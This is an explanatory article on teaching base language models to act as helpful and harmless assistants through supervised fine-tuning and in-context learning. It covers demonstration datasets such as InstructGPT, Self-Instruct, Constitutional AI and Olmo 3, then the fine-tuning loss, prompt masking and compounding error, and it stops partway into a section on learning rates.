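# Teaching a Base Language Model to Be Helpful and Harmless by Example: Supervised Fine-Tuning and In-Context Learning

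## What is a base model, and how can examples change its behaviour?

A base model is a language model trained only to predict how text continues. It results from pretraining, the first stage in building an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. A base model contains a great deal of information about the world, but it does not reliably answer questions, and its training does not identify which requests an assistant should decline.

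Examples of good answers can change a base model's behaviour. Each example, called a demonstration, pairs a prompt with a response that shows the wanted behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model further on a set of demonstrations. In in-context learning (ICL), they leave the model unchanged and put a few demonstrations before each new question. ICL that aims to make a base model act as a helpful and harmless assistant is usually called in-context alignment.

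### Next-token prediction

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of the United States is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Washington". To produce a longer passage, the software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. It repeats these steps until the model produces a special token that marks the end of a text, or until the text reaches a length limit.

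Two things fix the probabilities. One is the text so far, and the other is the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network that training adjusts. In symbols, the model computes

p(next token | text so far; θ)

where θ stands for the weights. During pretraining, the computer compares the model's prediction with the token that really came next in some document, then shifts θ slightly so that this token becomes more probable. It does so on an enormous scale. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of models whose pretraining ran to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, academic papers and similar material. The formula also shows where examples can act. Demonstrations in the prompt change the text so far; fine-tuning changes θ.

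### What a base model does with a plain question

In pretraining text, a question is often followed by something other than its answer. The next line of a quiz sheet is another question, and someone posting on a forum explains why they are asking. A base model reproduces these patterns because they are likely continuations. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on turning base models into assistants, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Fortune (2022) described the same problem with GPT-3, OpenAI's main commercial model at the time. A customer who asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might well get back more requests like it.

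*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists four ways that base models without further training tend to respond to a question. They repeat it, make up extra questions, add background to it, or answer it incoherently or not very helpfully.

Drift is a related failure that affects large models too. Lambert prints what Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model with 405 billion weights, wrote after the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly begins with George W. Bush, but then moves on to other topics, including the governor of Florida, a deadline under a law on internet gambling, a convention on plant varieties and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a model with assistant training, gives Bush's name and dates in office and stops. The base model had the fact available but lacked any tendency to treat the line as a question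 with one short answer.

It has become less accurate to describe a base model as a model of raw text, because developers now often end pretraining with a shorter stage, called midtraining, on selected data. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, and Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions with responses, as well as worked reasoning, to prepare the model for later training. The resulting model is still not a dependable assistant. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used three examples in the prompt to get answers from base models, including the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, because such models tend to be unstable when asked directly.

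### Helpful and harmless

Much of the present use of the terms "helpful" and "harmless" comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. According to the paper, a helpful assistant makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, as concisely and efficiently as it can, and asks for any details it needs. Ideally, it also redirects requests that are based on a misunderstanding. For example, somebody who asks how to build a website in assembly language, a notation close to the processor's own instructions, probably needs to hear about another approach.

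A harmless assistant avoids offensive and discriminatory content, whether open or implied. It politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, ideally even when the user has disguised the purpose, and it takes care with advice that could have serious consequences. Askell and colleagues add that what counts as harm varies between people and cultures, and also depends on who is asking and where. Their full list also includes honesty. They argue that honesty follows from helpfulness and harmlessness, since people value it, but they list it separately because they think it deserves its own attention.

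Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. The paper's example is a person who wants help building a bomb to use against others. No answer, however well written, can both give this person what they want and protect the people they would harm, so whoever builds the assistant has to decide whose interests prevail. But an assistant that refuses every request touching on danger will also turn away chemistry students and crime novelists, which sacrifices helpfulness for very little safety.

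Developers now write such decisions down at length. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to help by attending to a person's deeper interests and intentions, rather than by naively following instructions or pleasing the user. When there is a conflict, safety and ethics generally take priority over helpfulness, but they call for an overall judgement instead of a strict ranking and expect most everyday work to involve no conflict.

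A base model has no such ordering. It continues a request for bomb-making instructions as it would any other text, and the continuation might be a refusal, a thriller scene or the instructions, depending on which kind of document the request most resembles.

### One demonstration, used in two ways

Lin and colleagues use a demonstration that works for both methods. In it, a user asks about some common types of renewable energy. The assistant greets the user, lists solar, wind, hydropower, geothermal and biomass energy with a few sentences on each, and ends by inviting more questions.

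Before using a conversation for fine-tuning, a developer has to mark who is speaking with a chat template, a fixed pattern that turns the conversation into a single sequence of tokens. The template labels each message with a role: "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, and "system" for an optional opening message. The developer uses this opening message, called the system prompt, to give the model information or standing instructions that the user normally does not see, such as today's date or, in Lambert's example, an order to answer in the style of a pirate.

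Most templates mark the boundaries with special tokens used only for this purpose. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains why ordinary words work less well. If "User:" marked the start of a turn, a user who asked how developers use "User:" would appear to start a new turn mid-sentence.

Once the renewable-energy exchange is in this form, training goes through the assistant's answer token by token and adjusts the weights to make each token more probable given the ones before it, as in pretraining. One exchange changes the model little, but after thousands of varied ones, it tends to follow any user message with an answer and to produce the end-of-turn marker once the answer is complete. A later user who asks about bread or tax law then gets an answer in the manner of the demonstrations, even though none of them is in the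 prompt.

ICL gives the model the same exchange as plain text. The developer writes a query heading, the question about renewable energy, an answer heading, and the answer. The developer then adds another query heading, the new user's question, and an answer heading with nothing under it. Since a courteous, well-organised answer follows each earlier question in the document, the most likely continuation is another answer of that kind. Ordinary headings are a sensible choice because a base model generally has only a few special tokens, which mark the start and end of a text and padding, and none for the turns of a conversation.

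Lin and colleagues use two more demonstrations, including one in which the assistant politely declines a request for ways to torture a friend, and put a system prompt above all three. For a base model, a system prompt is more text at the top of the document. It works to the extent that documents beginning with a description of a careful assistant tend to go on to show one.

A base model may keep writing after its answer, because the pattern in the text so far suggests that another query comes next. The software running the model can cut the text off at that point. Askell and colleagues ended the assistant's turn when the model wrote the label for the human speaker.

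### Weights last, context does not

Fine-tuning alters the weights, and everyone who later uses the model gets the altered version. To undo the change, a developer has to go back to a saved copy or train again. Demonstrations in a prompt act only while they are there. If the developer deletes them, the next question meets the same base model as before, with the same habit of drifting. Writing D for the demonstrations and q for a new question, the two methods draw the answer from different distributions:

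- ICL: p(answer | D, q; θ)
- SFT: p(answer | q; θ′), where θ′ stands for the weights after training on D

Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference between prompting and fine-tuning with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt will almost certainly continue with 64. A model fine-tuned on the list will not start its next text with 64, because it has learned that counting sequences are common, not that one is under way. It will, however, pick up the pattern quickly if somebody starts to count. In the same way, fine-tuning on conversations makes similar conversations more likely in general, whereas a prompt gives the model a conversation to continue.

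A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. The system prompt, the demonstrations, the conversation so far and the answer in progress all have to fit inside it. The models of Askell and colleagues had a window of 8,192 tokens in 2021, and their prompt of 14 example conversations, at 4,600 words, filled more than half of it. Olmo 3 handles about 65,000 tokens. Anthropic lists a million for its current flagship Claude models, enough for roughly three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The three demonstrations and system prompt of Lin and colleagues come to 1,011 tokens, about an eighth of the 2021 window and a thousandth of the million-token one. Limited space was once a serious objection to ICL, but it no longer is for a handful of short demonstrations, although the model still has to process them in every conversation.

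### Where supervised fine-tuning comes in the sequence

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, and SFT normally comes first. OpenAI set this pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how the company collected demonstrations from hired labellers, fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, and then gathered rankings of the model's outputs for further training. Lambert puts the number of demonstrations in the first step at about 10,000. A textbook chapter in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still teaches the same order of pretraining, fine-tuning and preference tuning. In the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), SFT is explicitly meant to teach the chat template, and preference training follows.

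Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first for a practical reason. Later stages improve a model by scoring what it writes, and a score means little if the model has written a list of new questions instead of an answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, says that SFT gives answers a form that reinforcement learning can grade.

Newer recipes have added stages and reordered some of them. Many include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer to a mathematics problem or runs the code it wrote. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) has eight stages, starting with SFT on about nine million samples and ending with preference training. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares several open models and reports that Apertus 1.5 goes through reinforcement learning before preference training, while one branch of Olmo 3 applies reinforcement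 learning directly to the base model, without SFT. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often omit preference training for models meant for reasoning or agent work.

Some developers add preference training, which compares responses. In SFT, each demonstration shows one acceptable response, with no example of what to avoid, and training raises the probability of each of its tokens in turn. In preference training, a person or another model judges which of two or more responses to the same prompt is better, so the assistant is trained on judgements of whole responses, including bad ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict these judgements, then adjust the assistant so that its responses score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on pairs of responses.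 Lambert credits these methods with the warmth and reliability that people now expect of assistants, and argues that their effects carry over to new kinds of request much better than those of SFT. RLHF also costs more than SFT, and because the reward model only approximates what people want, too much training against it can make the answers worse.

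## Where do the demonstrations come from?

A set of demonstrations for in-context learning can be small enough for one person to write. Fine-tuning sets run from about a thousand demonstrations to several million, and developers build them in roughly four steps. They gather prompts, obtain a response to each, discard pairs that fail some check, and decide how much of each kind of material to keep. For InstructGPT, OpenAI paid people to write the responses. Developers of more recent open models get most of their responses from other language models.

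### InstructGPT's forty contractors

OpenAI had trouble with the first step because it wanted prompts that read like instructions, and GPT-3 customers rarely wrote them. They usually wrote the beginning of a text for the model to continue. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives the example of a user who wanted baby names and typed a heading and two names, then left the third line blank.

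OpenAI asked its contractors to write three kinds of prompts. For plain prompts, they invented any task they liked, aiming for variety. For few-shot prompts, they wrote an instruction, such as naming the sentiment of a tweet, followed by several queries and their answers. For user-based prompts, they worked from the uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. Another contractor first rewrote those applications as vague tasks so that nobody could recognise the applicants.

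The first model trained this way went into a public trial in early 2021, and customers began to send it real instructions. OpenAI collected these from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where a notice told users that the company might train on what they typed. It dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, took at most 200 from any one user, and filtered personal information out of the training prompts. It also split the prompts by user, so the test prompts came only from people whose prompts were not used in training.

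About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote the responses. OpenAI screened candidates by having them flag sensitive passages and rank model outputs, looking for about 75% agreement with its own researchers. Candidates also answered some sensitive prompts, with a target score of about six out of seven, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech.

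The training set had 12,725 prompts, 11,295 from contractors and 1,430 from customers. There were fewer distinct instructions than prompts, because OpenAI turned each few-shot instruction into several training examples by changing which query the model had to answer. The responses were short, and half of those to contractors' prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

Harmlessness played little part in this set. Only 0.9% of the training prompts touched on sensitive content, and OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. When the contractors judged the finished models, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. OpenAI explained that refusals raised design questions it had not settled, because different applications carry different risks and a model taught to refuse might also turn away innocent requests.

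The effort spent on prompts seems to have helped. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on two public collections, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Both collections recast existing language-processing datasets as instructions. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, the two resulting models did slightly worse than the one trained on 13,000 demonstrations. Public datasets tend to cover tasks that software can score, such as classification and question answering, but those two made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while brainstorming and open-ended writing made up about 57%.

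### Tasks and answers written by a model

People find it hard to think up thousands of varied tasks, and many tasks need an expert to answer them. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) therefore wrote only 175 tasks by hand and used in-context learning to have GPT-3, a base model, generate the rest of the fine-tuning data. In each round, their program listed eight instructions from the pool of tasks in a prompt, six written by people and two by the model, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones. GPT-3 then wrote an input, if the task needed one, and an output, again by following examples in the prompt.

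When GPT-3 wrote the input before the label for a classification task, it tended to write inputs that fit one label. For a task about spotting grammatical errors, for instance, it mostly wrote correct sentences. For classification tasks, the program therefore had GPT-3 list the possible labels first and then write an input for each one. The program also discarded new instructions that overlapped too much with one already in the pool, instructions about images or graphs, duplicates, and outputs that only repeated the input. This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples.

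Many of the examples were flawed. When one of the researchers checked 200, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable, and 54% of the examples were sound in every part. Even so, training GPT-3 on the examples raised its score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by overlap with reference answers. An early InstructGPT model, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, scored 40.8.

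Flawed data could help this much partly because GPT-3, before fine-tuning, responded to instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop. Even a wrong answer in the right form shows the model that it should answer the instruction and then stop. Correctness also mattered. When Wang and colleagues replaced all the outputs with ones from a later, stronger InstructGPT model, the fine-tuned model did 10% better in human ratings. Adding more of GPT-3's own examples brought little further gain after about 16,000 instructions.

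Taking answers from a stronger model is called distillation. If X is a set of prompts and T is the stronger model, or teacher, the training set is

{(x, T(x)) : x in X}

Alpaca, an early and widely used dataset, was built this way. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) describes it as Self-Instruct queries with answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. The same paper extends Self-Instruct to safety by having the model first propose topics and then write adversarial instructions about them, because a model otherwise gives such requests little coverage.

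A model can also write prompts for answers that people have already written. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) started with human-written web pages and used a lightly fine-tuned model to write an instruction that each page could answer. The model then selected the best pairs of instructions and pages for further training. After two rounds, the resulting version of Meta's LLaMA model ranked first on the Alpaca leaderboard among LLaMA-based models that had not been trained on another model's answers.

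### One harmful request, from draft to training pair

A developer needs responses that decline harmful requests, but a model trained only to be helpful will not reliably write them at the first attempt. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, got such responses by having the model correct its own answers. They started with an Anthropic assistant trained with RLHF only to be helpful, and gave it prompts that people had written to provoke bad behaviour.

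In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. In its draft, the assistant cheerfully agrees and recommends a made-up app called VeryEasyHack. The program then adds a fixed instruction to identify ways in which the assistant's last response was harmful, unethical or illegal. The assistant writes a critique saying that breaking into someone else's network invades their privacy and may be illegal. The program then adds another fixed instruction, to rewrite the response without the harmful content. In the revision, the assistant calls hacking the neighbour's wifi an invasion of privacy, advises strongly against it and warns of legal trouble.

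The program makes the training pair by joining the user's original request to the revised answer, leaving out the draft, the critique and both instructions. The pair used to fine-tune the base model therefore contains only a request to break into a network and an answer in which the assistant declines and gives a reason.

The revision has the same form as the draft, so the program can repeat the cycle. Bai and colleagues ran it four times for each prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. Each principle consists of a request for a critique and a matching request for a revision. The assistant sometimes wrote a critique when it was asked for a revision, so the researchers added worked examples of both to its prompt. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the baiting prompts, and a base model that had seen examples wrote another 140,335. To keep the new model useful, Bai and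 colleagues also included ordinary answers from the helpful assistant, two for each of 135,296 human-written requests.

The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Later revisions raised the harmlessness score further but lowered the helpfulness score. Both scores came from models trained on human preferences, and Bai and colleagues trust these models less when the scores are high. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and large models produced almost equally harmless revisions without them. Bai and colleagues kept the critique step because it makes the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

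In conversations with crowdworkers, the fine-tuned model was more helpful and more harmless than the base model. It was less helpful and less harmless than an assistant trained by RLHF on human judgements of both qualities, so Bai and colleagues went on to reinforcement learning. No one labelled harmful answers, but people still wrote the principles and many of the prompts, and made the preference judgements used to train the original helpful assistant. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles ad hoc, for research.

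### Two million prompts for Olmo 3

The Olmo 3 models of late 2025 come with a full account of their data. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without first writing out long reasoning, has 2,152,112 prompts. InstructGPT had less than a hundredth of that, and Olmo 3's predecessor, OLMo 2, had 939,000 samples according to *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025). Grouped by subject, the set looks like this:

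| Material | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles and other checkable reasoning | 470,454 | 21.9% |
| Chat and precise instructions | 446,371 | 20.7% |
| Coding | 328,614 | 15.3% |
| Mathematics | 269,937 | 12.5% |
| Tool use | 227,579 | 10.6% |
| Safety | 110,295 | 5.1% |
| Science | 103,825 | 4.8% |
| Multilingual | 99,987 | 4.6% |
| Other | 95,050 | 4.4% |

The largest source of chat prompts is WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The safety prompts come from three public datasets: CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. The same three supply about 4% of the set for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length.

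Several models wrote the responses. For Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. For tool use, they recorded about 29,000 sessions in which agents built on OpenAI models worked with real search tools. They also used OpenAI models to simulate another 200,000 entire sessions, including the user's request, the tool's output and the assistant's messages. In some of these, the assistant declines because it lacks the right tool or enough information. For Think, QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, answered most of the mathematics and coding prompts, and DeepSeek R1 answered the chat and safety prompts.

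The filters differ by subject. QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 answers to each coding prompt, and a program kept the ones that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. Where a prompt set an exact condition, another program checked that the answer met it. Other filters removed traces of the teacher models: mentions of other AI developers, their models' cut-off dates, and reasoning with too much Chinese text or with Chinese political values. Ettinger and colleagues also reduced the number of greetings and of requests that Olmo could not meet, such as making a picture. To keep test questions out of the training data, they removed any example that contained at least half of the eight-token sequences in a test item.

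To decide how much of each category to include, they trained trial models on 100,000 mixed examples, then on the same examples plus up to 100,000 from a single category. In the trials for Instruct, adding WildChat helped most, raising the average over eight tests from 29.0 to 30.9. Adding data on precise instructions raised the instruction-following score from 61.7 to 74.1 but lowered the coding score from 23.2 to 14.6. Adding safety data lowered the average to 27.0 and the coding score to 14.0.

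None of the eight tests measures safety, so the comparison could show this apparent drop from training for harmlessness but not any gain in safety. Adding safety data doesn't always lower the average, either. In the matching trials for Think, it raised the average from 39.2 to 40.9. The final mixture kept some data from every category.

Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Instruct by fine-tuning the base model first on the Think set and then on the Instruct set. Starting with the Think set raised a trial model's average score by 3.3 points without making its answers noticeably longer.

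### Which properties of the data matter

Recipes like this one change many things at once, so it is hard to tell why a dataset works. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, ran a more controlled comparison. They took 12 base models of about 7 billion weights and ten datasets, cut each dataset to 1,000 or 20,000 examples, and trained 1,070 models. Their main results cover ten of the base models and 12 tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following.

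The best predictor of improvement was the perplexity of the training data under the base model. Perplexity measures how unexpected a model finds a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | text before it; θ))

where the sum runs over all N tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Datasets with lower perplexity, closer to what the base model would have written anyway, brought larger gains on many tests and for many models. The length of the examples had only a modest effect. Similarity of topic between the training data and the test also predicted less than perplexity did, although mathematical data did help with mathematics.

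Harada and colleagues found that models trained on 20,000 examples had no consistent advantage over those trained on 1,000. Their extra examples came from the same dataset, whereas many of Olmo 3's two million prompts were added to teach new skills such as tool use, so this finding may not contradict Olmo 3's approach. It agrees better with *Self-Instruct*, where performance levelled off as the data grew.

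Among general-purpose sets, Alpaca and another large synthetic set, UltraChat, gave steady gains. LIMA, a carefully chosen set of about 1,000 examples, gave smaller gains. FLAN lowered most scores, which fits OpenAI's experience with it. Yet Olmo 3 includes about 90,000 FLAN prompts, and in the trials for Instruct, adding them raised the average score from 29.0 to 30.3. A dataset that works poorly alone can still be useful in a mixture. Harada and colleagues also found that the effect of each dataset varied considerably between base models.

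These results are correlations across ten datasets, and Harada and colleagues note that they may not hold for larger models. The results also provide little evidence about harmlessness, because none of the 12 tests measures whether a model declines a dangerous request. A good refusal may be the kind of text to which a base model assigns low probability.

### People or models as authors

A survey by Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm*, sorts demonstrations into those written by experts, those copied from larger models and those a model produces by improving its own output, and describes the choice as a trade-off between quality, scale and cost. Models can produce far more demonstrations than people can. The 200,000 invented tool sessions for Olmo 3 alone outnumber InstructGPT's demonstrations by more than fifteen to one. Models also make it easier to change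 what the demonstrations should teach. OpenAI revised its instructions to contractors during the project, and people would have had to rewrite any earlier responses that no longer fitted. With critique and revision, a developer can edit a principle and run the program again.

Demonstrations from a single teacher model are probably also more consistent than those from a group of people, and so may be easier for a base model to predict. OpenAI's contractors, though screened and trained, agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons between outputs. This difference in consistency may partly explain why Alpaca did better than the mostly human-written LIMA in Harada and colleagues' tests, but the two datasets differ in many ways besides authorship.

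The case for human authors is stronger when it comes to errors. One person's mistake affects only the demonstrations that person writes, while a teacher model's habit can recur wherever the model is used, as GPT-3's preference for one label did. Wang and colleagues warn that repeated rounds of generation could amplify stereotypes, and they expect their method to work worst for unusual requests, which are rare in pretraining text. A teacher can also pass on traits that no reader would notice in its answers, and training on another model's text can make a model lose some of its own abilities. Forty people still share some blind spots. Of the 19 contractors who answered OpenAI's survey, about three-quarters were under 35 and more than 40% came from the Philippines or Bangladesh, and OpenAI acknowledged that InstructGPT reflected the preferences of a particular group.

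The source of the demonstrations matters more when the answers are hard to check. A program can run code, test whether a reply has the required number of words, or search it for the name of a rival company. There is no comparable test for whether an assistant was right to decline a borderline request, so the safety examples in a training mixture depend more than the others on the judgement of the person or model that wrote them.

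## How does fine-tuning turn demonstrations into new weights?

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights as pretraining does, in small steps that make the next token more probable. These steps reduce the loss, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the text. In fine-tuning, the loss usually covers only the assistant's side of the conversation.

### The loss and one update

For a prompt x and a demonstrated response with tokens y₁ to y_N, the loss is the average negative log-probability of the response tokens:

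L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

The loss is zero if the model gives every token in the response a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability of any of those tokens approaches zero. It is also the logarithm of the response's perplexity.

Suppose the response is a refusal with three tokens, "I", "can't" and "help". The table shows the model's probabilities before and after an update.

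| Token | Probability before | −log p | Probability after | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| can't | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| help | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Average (the loss) | | 1.07 | | 0.53 |

The probability of the whole refusal is the product of the three, so it rises from 4% to about 20%. A real update moves the probabilities much less than this. It follows the rule

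θ_new = θ − η × ∇L(θ)

where ∇L, the gradient, contains the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Developers normally average the gradient over a batch of demonstrations, often 32, before each step.

Some demonstrated tokens influence the weights more than others. A language model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. At each position, the gradient pushes the demonstrated token's score up with a strength of 1 − p, where p is that token's current probability, and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to its own current probability. In the example, the upward pushes are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, so "can't", the least probable token, has the most effect.

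### Why developers usually mask the prompt

The sum in the loss includes only response tokens, a practice developers call masking. The prompt still influences the predictions because it is part of the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for masking: an assistant has to answer the user's questions, not predict them, and training on prompts can lead a model to memorise them. Askell and colleagues found that masking improved their results significantly.

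Fully masking the prompt may not work best. A developer can instead multiply the loss on prompt tokens by a weight between 0, which is full masking, and 1. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested such weights on data with short responses. Values from 0.01 to 0.5 gave the best results on multiple-choice tests and short answers, while values near 1 worked better for long answers. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports a similar pattern for five models and three datasets: a low-to-moderate weight on the prompt beat full masking, and the resulting models were also better starting points for preference training. One possible reason is that a response of a few words gives the model little to learn from, and the prompt adds some relevant text.

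### What the loss aims at when good answers vary

Demonstrators do not all answer alike. Let q(y | x) be the probability that a demonstrator, or a whole group of them, responds to prompt x with y. With many demonstrations, the loss on whole responses approaches

−Σ q(y | x) log p(y | x; θ) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. H(q) measures how varied the demonstrators' responses are, and training cannot change it. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrators to the model:

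KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y | x) log [q(y | x) / p(y | x; θ)]

The KL divergence between the demonstrator's distribution and the model's is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. Sun (2024) shows in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that minimising the SFT loss means minimising this divergence. Context distillation also minimises a KL divergence, but with the prompted model in the demonstrator's place.

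This version is called forward KL because it averages over the demonstrators' responses. If demonstrators sometimes give a response that the model almost never gives, the ratio inside the logarithm becomes very large. The model therefore has to spread its probability over everything the demonstrators do, which is called mass-covering.

If half the demonstrators answer a borderline medical question and half decline, a model that does each half the time has a loss of 0.69, treating each response as a single outcome. A model that answers 99% of the time has a loss of 2.31. The evenly split model has the lowest possible loss, even if the developer would prefer one that always answers or always declines. Matching the mix of demonstrations is useful when the request is to write a poem, because it preserves variety. But if 5% of the demonstrations for some dangerous kind of request comply with it,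 a model that fits them perfectly will comply 5% of the time.

When the model cannot match the demonstrators exactly, covering all their responses may also mean giving some probability to responses that none of them would write. Reverse KL, which averages over the model's own responses, favours concentrating on one good kind of response and leaving out the rest. Sun suggests that forward KL suits tasks with a narrow range of right answers, and that reverse KL may suit open-ended ones better, but bases this on mathematics rather than experiments. Reverse KL is also harder to use, because it depends on the unknown probability that the demonstrators would have written the model's responses. Sun proposes training a second model to tell demonstrations from the assistant's responses and using its output as an estimate.

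### Compounding error

During training, the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens, but in use it predicts from tokens it produced itself. If it begins another sentence when it should have written the end-of-turn marker, the demonstrations contain no example of how to continue from there.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of leaving the demonstrated path at each token, whatever came before. About 13% of its 200-token answers (0.99²⁰⁰) would stay on the path throughout.

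Researchers in robotics studied this problem well before chatbots. In imitation learning, a machine learns a task, such as driving, from recordings of an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

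J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

T is the number of steps, J is the expected total penalty when each step adds at most 1, and ε is the learner's error rate in situations that the expert reached. The learner has T chances to make a mistake, each with probability ε, and in the worst case a mistake spoils all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. For 200 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound allows 40 extra errors. If one mistake did not lead to others, the expected number would be 0.2. In some problems, the penalty does grow as fast as the bound allows.

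Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner performs the task, the expert labels the situations it reaches with the right action, and the learner trains on the old and new labels together. If ε is the error rate on the learner's own path, the extra loss over the task is at most uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add if the expert takes over afterwards. When mistakes are easy to recover from, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. Ordinary SFT has no such step, because the demonstrations are complete before training starts.

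### When the classical bound is too pessimistic

The quadratic bound assumes that training controls only the average error rate per step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the logarithmic loss controls more. The log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole response, so minimising the loss fits whole sequences. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

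shortfall in reward ≤ 8R × log(2M/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest possible total reward, and M is the number of policies the learner can choose between. The length of the task does not appear. If R stays fixed, as when a user gives one score to a whole answer, longer answers need no more demonstrations. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with length and so does the shortfall, but in proportion to the length and not to its square.

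The learner also has to use the same weights at every step, as language models do. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that imitation did not get worse as tasks got longer. In a simplified test of text generation, length also made little difference, but the results were less clear.

Two of the assumptions fit assistants less well. The first is that the expert does not vary. Human demonstrators do, and for them Foster and colleagues prove only a weaker result: the shortfall generally shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The proof also assumes that some setting of the weights would reproduce the expert exactly, but a person who looks up a fact before answering may write things that a small model cannot predict. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at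 the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that errors can compound again when no setting of the weights matches the demonstrator. Other training methods can reduce the problem, but there is a limit to how much any efficient method can help.

The 13% figure is also pessimistic because it counts every departure from the demonstrator's wording as a failure. A model that writes "sun" where the demonstrator wrote "solar" has usually done no harm. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction formally. A single wrong token rules out an exact match, but an answer judged by meaning fails only once the model has committed to a meaning from which it can no longer reach the intended one.

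Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that few tokens are decisive in this way. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. In a 200-token answer, that would be 18 tokens. If only those could ruin the answer, and each had a 1% chance of doing so, about 83% of answers would avoid a ruinous error. The true figure could be lower, since decisive tokens are probably harder to get right. Arbuzov and colleagues took no measurements of their own, and dependence on distant context is only a rough guide to which tokens are decisive. But today's models write coherent answers of many pages, which would be almost impossible if every token had an independent 1% chance of ruining the answer.

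### Learning rate and epochs

How far the weights move depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of epochs, or complete passes through the demonstrations. The loss does not determine how far they should move.

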